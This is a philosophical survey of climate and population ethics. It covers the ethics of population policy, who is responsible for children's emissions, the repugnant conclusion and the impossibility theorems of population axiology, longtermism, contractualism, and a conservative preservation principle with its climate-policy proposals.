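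Ecocentric theories, on which species and ecosystems matter for their own sake, are the most permissive of the five families of theory that Andersson and colleagues consider. Deep ecologists, for example, hold that nonhuman life cannot flourish unless the human population falls substantially. Andersson and colleagues point out that environmental damage also depends on consumption and technology, so even these theories require population policies only when nothing else would work. They still class ecocentric policies as ends-oriented. This is puzzling, because the end is healthy ecosystems, and a smaller population is one means to that end.

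Consequentialists can in principle accept any policy that has better results than the alternatives, including a coercive one. Robin Attfield defends China's one-child policy on the assumption that gentler methods would have failed and catastrophe would have followed. But in practice consequentialists usually oppose coercion. Even David Benatar, who thinks it would be better if people stopped having children, warns that enforcement would require intrusive policing and drive women to give birth in secret without medical help. These judgments are about effects on people who would exist whatever the policy. A consequentialist who also counts the happiness of the people whose births the policy prevents might reach a very different conclusion.

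Libertarians reject coercive policies, except possibly in self-defence against parents whose children would impose on others, but they can accept some incentives. Colin Hickey and colleagues propose that incentives be transparent, go to prospective parents rather than officials, and encourage early choices such as using contraception. A tax on having children is harder to defend, and Andersson and colleagues think libertarians could justify it only as a charge for costs that parents impose on others. Betsy Hartmann objects that desperately poor people have no free choice, so an offer of money may pressure them as effectively as a threat.

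Feminist critics add that population programmes have often targeted poor women and minorities, even though the poor emit least. They favour education, contraception and greater economic independence for women, which are worthwhile in themselves and tend to lower birth rates. Sarah Conly argues that one child is enough to satisfy the right to reproduce, which would leave room for legal limits. Those who base the right on a woman's control of her own body are unlikely to agree that it ends after one birth.

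Fairness theorists disagree about who should bear the costs of children. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams hold that if people choose to have a child who uses scarce resources, it is unfair to make non-parents share the cost. Serena Olsaretti replies that everyone is somebody's child, and that public spending on children gives children their fair share rather than doing their parents a favour. Clare Heyward warns that withdrawing support would punish the children born afterwards.

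Andersson and colleagues conclude that most ethical theories can justify some population policies, depending on assumptions about whose births a policy targets, for what reasons, and which consequences count. They still consider the justification "very problematic". Their survey suggests that the theories agree more about particular policies than this conclusion implies. Girls' schooling and voluntary contraception would satisfy most of them, though a strict libertarian would object to the taxes funding these policies.

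### Whose emissions they are

Under Casal and Williams's argument, parents are responsible for what their children use. In his thesis, Torpman argues that on libertarian principles this holds only while the children are young, when their consumption counts against their parents' share. Once children are mature enough to be persons, they own themselves and are responsible for what they do. Their parents caused them to exist, but their emissions now result from the actions of another moral agent. People may therefore have as many children as they like, provided that having and raising them violates nobody's rights, although a large family makes it harder to keep within the provisos.

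This is hard to reconcile with what Torpman says about having children later. He claims that the timing argument applies to individuals as well as societies, because each of us has a duty not to emit more than a fair share. But a parent who has a child at thirty supports that child for as many years as one who has a child at twenty-two. If grown children's emissions are their own, waiting doesn't help the parent stay within her share.

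Torpman later took a different approach to responsibility for emissions in general, in *Inducement-Based Emissions Accounting* (2023). The usual accounting methods assign emissions to whoever extracts the fuel, makes the goods or consumes them, or divide them among all three. Torpman argues that each method gives the wrong answer in some clear case. If Ukraine uses Polish weapons made from Swedish iron to resist a Russian invasion, the emissions from using them seem to be Russia's responsibility, even though Russia did not extract, produce or consume anything. He proposes assigning emissions to agents in proportion to how much they induce them, where inducing emissions means saliently raising their probability.

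Torpman does not apply this method to parents, but it fits badly with the thesis. Russia answers for emissions that Ukraine chose to cause, and a company that advertises a new device answers for emissions its customers chose to cause, so a later decision by another agent evidently does not end responsibility. Conceiving a child makes that child's emissions far more likely, so parents seem to be inducers even of their adult children's emissions. Torpman could answer that a person's birth is only a background condition of what she does at forty, since he uses the word "saliently" to exclude such conditions. But he explains the word only as making a significant contribution, which does not settle whether birth counts as a background condition. The child's own choices also raise the probability of her emissions, especially luxury ones. Where nobody can work out the proportions, Torpman suggests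 dividing responsibility equally among the inducers, which might mean a three-way split between a child and her parents.

Torpman uses the method only to decide who emissions belong to. He leaves open who should pay for them, which may also depend on wealth and on who has benefited. In *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*, Düvel and García-Portela (2026) argue that a fair accounting method must track moral responsibility. If they are right, raising the probability of emissions may not be enough to make those emissions the parents', and we also need to know what parents can reasonably answer for.

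Olsaretti and Trifan, in *My Child, Whose Emissions?*, divide the question in two. They compare an American couple who live frugally and have one child with a childless couple who drive an SUV and often fly across the Atlantic. Some philosophers consider the two choices equally wrong, partly because of a study that attributed 9,441 tonnes of emissions to the decision to have one more child in the United States. That figure includes shares of later descendants' emissions and assumes that people keep emitting as they do now. The corresponding figure for Bangladesh is 56 tonnes.

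Olsaretti and Trifan first argue that the frugal couple have not exceeded their fair share, while the childless couple have. Everyone benefits when a new generation grows up to work, pay taxes and maintain institutions. It would be unfair to leave the whole burden of this to parents, so non-parents should help cover the emissions to which each child is entitled. They think this probably holds for one child per family.

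Olsaretti and Trifan then argue that by not having a child, the frugal couple could on their own prevent all the emissions of that child and every later descendant, and that nobody else has both the power and the right to make that choice. When others are failing to do their part and the harm is serious, this gives the couple a weighty reason not to have the child, much as a passer-by has a reason to rescue someone from a pond. Olsaretti and Trifan leave open whether it amounts to an obligation. That depends largely on how great a sacrifice it is to remain childless and how much the descendants would emit. If the world stops emitting within the child's lifetime, most of the emissions expected from later generations would not occur.

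On Torpman's libertarian view, parents bear the full burden of a young child's emissions and none of an adult child's, whereas on Olsaretti and Trifan's view, parents share the burden with others from the start but have reason to consider everything their descendants will emit. A libertarian would reject the second claim because it rests on a duty to help others, which libertarians deny that self-owners have. An emissions egalitarian already accepts something close to the first claim, that the burden is shared. If every newborn is entitled to an equal share of emissions, everyone else's share shrinks slightly, whether or not they are parents.

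Torpman's advice to individuals to have children later therefore makes more sense as a way of preventing harm than as a way of staying within a fair share. For many people, waiting a few years is a much smaller sacrifice than having no children. But it also prevents much less harm, because a couple who waits may have just as many descendants, and the climate benefit depends largely on how much cleaner the economy becomes in the meantime.

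## Two other grounds for duties to the future: the value of future lives and conservatism

When Torpman compared having children early with having them late, he set aside whether the ten billion extra people in World 1 would make it better. Other researchers at his institute spent six years on questions of that kind. He has since turned to conservatism, which might support a duty to the future without counting future lives.

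### The programme on climate ethics and future generations

Gustaf Arrhenius led the programme Climate Ethics and Future Generations from 2018 to 2024, with Krister Bykvist and Göran Duus-Otterström. As Arrhenius (2017) explains in *Climate ethics and future generations*, its main question was what we should do about climate change, given that our choices help determine who and how many people will exist. Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for the humanities and social sciences, funded it with a grant of 40.93 million kronor. The core team had 33 researchers, about half of them at the institute. Besides their philosophical work, they surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, China and Korea, and found that people care about future generations but often don't trust governments to carry out policies meant to benefit those generations.

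Torpman co-edited the last two of the programme's six volumes of working papers. *Studies on Climate Ethics and Future Generations Vol. 5* (Campbell and Torpman 2023) contains eleven papers, including his own on inducement-based accounting. *Vol. 6* (Mosquera and Torpman 2024) contains eight, none by him. Editors often publish arguments they don't accept, so the other papers are not evidence of what Torpman thinks.

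### The repugnant conclusion

Much of the programme concerned population axiology, the ranking of outcomes with different populations. In *Précis Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2017) compares a future of ten billion people per generation, most of whose lives are barely worth living, with a future of one billion who live about as well as the most fortunate people do today. Most people prefer the smaller population. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their sum of welfare, so the larger one may rank higher. If the one billion have a welfare of 90 each and the ten billion have 10 each, the sums are 90 billion and 100 billion. Parfit used the name "repugnant conclusion" for the general result that, for any population of people with very good lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

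Rejecting total utilitarianism is not enough to avoid this. In the table below, zero stands for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

| Step | People and their welfare | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 at 10 | 20 |
| Add two people | 2 at 10, 2 at 1 | 22 |
| Equalise | 4 at 6 | 24 |
| Add four people | 4 at 6, 4 at 1 | 28 |
| Equalise | 8 at 4 | 32 |
| Add eight people | 8 at 4, 8 at 1 | 40 |
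| Equalise | 16 at 3 | 48 |

Each addition creates people with lives worth living and takes nothing from anyone else, so it does not seem to make things worse. Each equalisation raises total and average welfare and removes inequality, so it seems an improvement. If every step leads to an outcome at least as good as the one before, sixteen people at 3 are better than two people at 10. By repeating the steps and adding people whose welfare is closer and closer to zero, we can bring everyone's welfare as near to zero as we like.

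### What the impossibility theorems prove

One might hope for a theory that blocks one of these steps at little cost. Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no theory can satisfy certain sets of conditions, each of which seems hard to deny. One of the theorems uses five conditions:

- If two futures contain equally many people, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.
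- For some number of people, giving them all very good lives instead of barely good ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight gain.
- A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it allows us to raise enough worse-off people to that person's new level.
- For some number of people with bad lives, adding them is no better than adding any number of people with good lives.
- Adding some number of people with very good lives is at least as good as adding some number of people with terrible lives together with any number whose lives are barely worth living.

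No ranking of outcomes satisfies all five conditions. The last is much weaker than a ban on the repugnant conclusion, because it rules out only a version in which the larger population also contains people with terrible lives.

Arrhenius argues the theorems are a problem for everyone who thinks welfare matters when other things are equal, not just for utilitarians. A libertarian who cares only about rights can ignore them, but anyone who accepts Torpman's utilitarian proviso has to address them, because different uses of resources may lead to populations of different sizes.

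Most of the programme's attempts to escape the theorems failed. Arrhenius reports that introducing uncertainty about outcomes leaves the original contradictions in place and creates new ones. A more promising idea is to consider only outcomes that people could really bring about. The contradictions may not arise among these, but someone would have to justify leaving the others out. In Mosquera and Torpman's volume, Bykvist treats the conditions as ideals that a theory can meet to different degrees. We could then prefer the theory that comes closest to meeting them all. We would still have to decide how much each condition matters, and people who disagree about the repugnant conclusion are likely to disagree about that too.

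### Does longtermism need extra lives to count?

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a moral priority, usually because so many people may live then. If every additional good life makes the world better, human extinction would be an enormous loss, and even a tiny reduction in its probability might outweigh large benefits to people alive now. The philosopher Kieran Setiya objects that additional lives are neutral, making the world neither better nor worse, so the longtermists' calculations rest on a mistake. In a paper in volume 5, Katie Steele argues that neutrality weakens longtermism much less than Setiya thinks.

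Some threats would make future people's lives worse without changing how many people there are. Steele's example is a very long-lasting tyranny, perhaps made possible by artificial superintelligence, that would make a vast number of lives worse. Being neutral about whether extra people exist gives no reason to care less about such threats.

The implications for extinction depend on what "neutral" means. John Broome interprets neutrality as incommensurability, so that an outcome with an extra person and the one without are not equally good, but neither is better. He rules out equal goodness because adding someone with a welfare of 4 would then leave the outcome exactly as good, and so would adding the same person with a welfare of 5. The two enlarged outcomes would therefore be equally good, although the added person is better off in one of them and nobody is worse off.

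Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because added lives can cancel out gains and losses to everyone else. In the table, adding two people at 1 to the original two at 10 does not make things worse, and equalising all four at 6 is then an improvement. Four people at 6 therefore can't be worse than two at 10, even though the original pair have lost 4 each. Added lives can cancel out gains in the same way. If we start with two people at 6, adding two more at 6 does not make things better. But four people at 6 are better than two at 10 and two at 1, so that unequal outcome can't be better than the original two at 6. Yet it gives the original pair 4 more each and adds two people with lives worth living.

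Steele concludes that neutrality may leave us with no welfare-based reason for or against making sacrifices now to prevent extinction. The donor in Thornley's example who gives no weight to additional lives could still choose the malaria charity, but might not be able to say that it does more good. Setiya could reply that this is enough for him, because nobody would then be *required* to prioritize preventing extinction.

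Parfit compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. Neutrality has the less welcome implication that the war that kills everyone may be no worse than peace, because the extra people who would exist under peace can cancel its benefits to those alive now. Steele's version has this result because it treats every good life as neutral, however good. Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes treating lives as neutral only up to some modest level of welfare. Very good additional lives would then make the world better, which avoids some of the strange results but brings back much of the case for preventing extinction.

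In their preface, Campbell and Torpman write that Steele shows that objections like Setiya's are mistaken. That judgement concerns only one argument against longtermism, and Steele does not defend longtermism either. She thinks the debate should turn to factual questions. Building better institutions might benefit everyone who is bound to exist and slightly increase the expected number of future people, while a direct attempt to prevent extinction might backfire and make a lasting tyranny more likely. In that case, even someone who counts every additional life might choose to build the institutions.

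### The cost of rejecting longtermism

Wilkinson (2023), in *How to neglect the long term*, asks what someone must give up to reject longtermism on moral grounds alone, whatever the facts are. His main arguments do not assume that extra lives count. In one outcome, a living person has a great life and two future people have okay lives. In the other, the living person has an okay life and two *different* future people have great lives. Someone with a person-affecting view may deny that the second outcome is better, since the first is better for the living person and worse for nobody.

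Wilkinson then introduces a third outcome with the same people as the first, but one of the future people now has a great life as well. This outcome is better than the first, because one person gains and nobody loses. Like the second, it has two great lives and one okay life, so the second and third are equally good if it doesn't matter who has which life. The second must therefore be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, one must hold that people's identities matter to how good an outcome is, that a gain to one person at nobody's expense need not be an improvement, or that "better than" is not transitive.

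Torpman's libertarians already refuse to treat one person as a substitute for another, so they would be willing to say that identities matter. Wilkinson therefore gives another argument that doesn't rely on the claim that identities don't matter. It still assumes that a gain to one person at nobody's expense is an improvement and that "at least as good as" is transitive, and it adds the weaker assumption that we can always compare outcomes containing equally many people. Given these assumptions, the view that helping the future is *never* better than helping the present implies that there are three outcomes in a cycle, each at least as good as the next. All three must then be equally good. But improving one life in one of them makes it better than another, which the view rules out. One could reply that outcomes containing different people are sometimes not comparable. That reply seems unattractive,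 because it makes it harder to say that Conservation is better than Depletion, or that it would be better if Clare waited to have a child.

Longtermists usually offer only a small chance of a huge benefit, so Wilkinson assumes a chance of no more than one in a thousand. Someone might agree that a guaranteed benefit to the future can be better but still reject such a gamble. Wilkinson shows that, if "better than" is transitive, this person must accept what he calls timidity, the view that at some point no increase in the value of a good outcome, however large, could make up for even the slightest fall in its chance. To extend the arguments to extinction, he needs the further premise that adding an extremely well-off person to an otherwise improved outcome does not make it worse than the original.

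Wilkinson suspects that these drawbacks are worse than those of accepting longtermism. However, he defines longtermism as a claim about which options are best, not about what anyone must do. A libertarian could therefore accept it and still deny that we may violate anyone's rights for the sake of the far future.

### Complaints without particular people

Contractualism might let us consider future people without adding up their welfare. On T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is right if a principle that nobody could reasonably reject permits it. People may reject a principle only because of what it would mean for them, so small benefits to many people cannot outweigh a large burden on one.

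In volume 5, Emil Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell test this theory on a choice between two futures with equally many people, where everyone in one future is better off and choosing it requires no extra sacrifice. We clearly ought to choose the better future, but because of the non-identity problem, nobody in the worse one would have a personal complaint. Rahul Kumar suggests that complaints belong instead to standpoints, such as that of a couple's future child. The couple owe certain consideration to whoever occupies that standpoint. When the numbers are equal, we can match each standpoint in one future with one in the other and compare how well off their occupants would be.

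The matching fails when the two futures contain different numbers of people. Suppose one future contains a moderately happy population, and the other contains a slightly happier group and a much less happy one. If we match the moderately happy people with the happier group, we should choose the larger population, but if we match them with the less happy group, we should not. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell see no principled way to choose between these matchings. They also discuss choosing by the largest complaint alone, wherever it arises, but this would favour creating a million people who each suffer terribly over creating one who suffers very slightly more. A contractualist could count the complaints of people who exist in only one of the futures, but would then be adding up welfare and would face the repugnant conclusion again.

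Scanlon has suggested that choosing the worse future might be wrong simply because it is worse, even though it wrongs nobody. Andersson, Arrhenius and Campbell reply that if the goodness of outcomes matters here, it should matter everywhere, so enough tiny benefits could outweigh one huge benefit after all. A contractualist might answer that the goodness of outcomes matters only as a tie-breaker when nobody has a complaint. Andersson et al. see no reason for this restriction, but someone who thinks that complaints matter more than outcomes may find it natural.

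### A conservative duty to preserve

Formas, a Swedish government research council, is funding Torpman's current project from 2024 to 2028. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Conservative climate justice for a sustainable transformation*, he and his colleagues are studying what conservatism's ethical principles are and what climate policies follow from them. They are also studying how people with different ideologies see those principles and policies, and how conservatism works as an identity in resistance to climate action.

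Torpman (2025) addresses the first question in *En konservativ etik?* ("A conservative ethic?"). He thinks every moral theory must explain what is valuable, how we should protect it, and for whom. The conservatives he describes value several things for their own sake, including traditions, community, stability, naturalness, the good life and whatever is well established. He considers whether all of these might reduce to the value of what is well established. But if established ways of life are good because they help people live well, the good life is the more basic value.

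For the second part of the theory, Torpman proposes a preservation principle, under which an act is right if and only if it preserves what is valuable. The principle requires people both to protect valuable things and to avoid destroying them. Avoiding destruction takes priority, so nobody may destroy one valuable thing to save another. He thinks conservatives can accept cautious, gradual and reversible changes, but can accept larger changes only to prevent more serious ones or to undo unjustified ones.

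Torpman interprets conservatism as giving direct moral standing only to human beings. It may limit a nation's duties to its own people or extend them to other nations with similar values. It can still support strong protection for nature, because landscapes and species are part of what people have inherited and value.

Torpman does not discuss the standing of future people in the article, but the preservation principle has implications for them. If we destroy an old forest or let a way of life die out, we lose something valuable, whoever is born afterwards. A conservative can therefore object to Depletion without finding anyone it harms, at least if it destroys things conservatives value, though this means giving up the person-affecting restriction. The principle also gives conservatives a reason to prevent extinction, which would end every human tradition, but this reason does not get stronger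 with the number of people who might otherwise live. The principle does not require us to make future people better off in ways that preserve nothing.

### Climate policy and the fear of upheaval

*Verktygslådan för en liberal-konservativ klimatomställning*, a policy brief from the project published by the Institute for Futures Studies, is more explicit about future people. It sets out proposals for a liberal-conservative climate transition and says that conservatism includes a responsibility to protect working ecosystems and social structures for future generations. The brief draws on a text Torpman wrote for the Swedish think tank Timbro in 2025. It proposes a broad greenhouse gas tax that also covers methane and nitrous oxide, with the revenue used to lower taxes on work. Governments would phase out exemptions gradually and ban fossil fuels in steps announced in advance, with compensation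 for the people and municipalities affected. It also proposes more local ownership of shared resources, and energy-efficient buildings and other measures that reduce emissions while helping communities adapt.

The emphasis on gradual change raises a serious problem, because cutting emissions quickly enough may require sudden and far-reaching changes to society. Torpman's project colleague Göran Duus-Otterström addressed this objection at a seminar in October. In *The Conservative Case for Ambitious Climate Policy*, Duus-Otterström (2026) accepts that such changes give conservatives a distinctive reason to oppose ambitious policy. He argues that they should still support it as the lesser evil, because without it either climate change will disrupt the social order even more or governments will resort to something more radical, such as geoengineering.

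This reply fits Torpman's exception for large changes that prevent more serious ones, but it seems to conflict with his rule against destroying one valuable thing to save another, because closing a coal mine may destroy the community around it. A conservative could answer that the mine's emissions are already destroying valuable things, so closing it stops the destruction. But the government would still be choosing which community suffers, and it could not use the rule against destruction to make that choice.

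Duus-Otterström also considers whether conservatives should prefer adapting to climate change over preventing it. The objection that they should is especially strong against the nationalist version of Torpman's theory. A rich northern country might be able to protect its own towns and traditions for a long time, and the nationalist version gives it no duty to protect anyone else's. The international version gives it more reason to cut emissions, but only for the sake of nations with similar values.

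Even a sound argument might not persuade many conservatives. Jylhä, Stanley and colleagues (2025) published three studies under the title *Conservative opposition to climate policy may be partially threat based*, which suggests that some conservatives oppose climate policy because they feel threatened. If so, compensation and advance notice may win more support than a proof that conservative principles require lower emissions.

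### Weighing present costs against distant benefits

Suppose a policy would take one unit of welfare from each of a million living people, and would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a billion future people from losing ten units each. The expected benefit is ten million units and the loss is one million, so a total utilitarian would adopt the policy. Someone who is neutral about extra lives could agree if the same number of people will exist either way. If the policy instead had a one-in-a-thousand chance of *creating* a billion people with a welfare of ten each, the total utilitarian would still adopt it, but the person who is neutral about extra lives might have no welfare-based reason to choose either option.

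Contractualists would compare what individuals stand to lose. Each future person could lose ten units but has an expected loss of only a hundredth of a unit, much less than the one unit each living person would certainly lose. The answer therefore depends on whether people can complain about the risk they face or only about what actually happens to them, which contractualists disagree about.

Conservatives would ask what the policy and the disaster would each destroy. A small fall in everyone's income might matter little to them, but the same total cost could matter a great deal if it fell on a few old mining towns and emptied them. They would also care more about a disaster that wiped out farming communities than about one that only slowed economic growth, even if both reduced welfare by the same amount. Appealing to caution doesn't show whether to adopt the policy, because adopting it and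 rejecting it both put valuable things at risk, and Torpman's principle does not specify how large a risk to one valuable thing justifies a loss to another that is certain.
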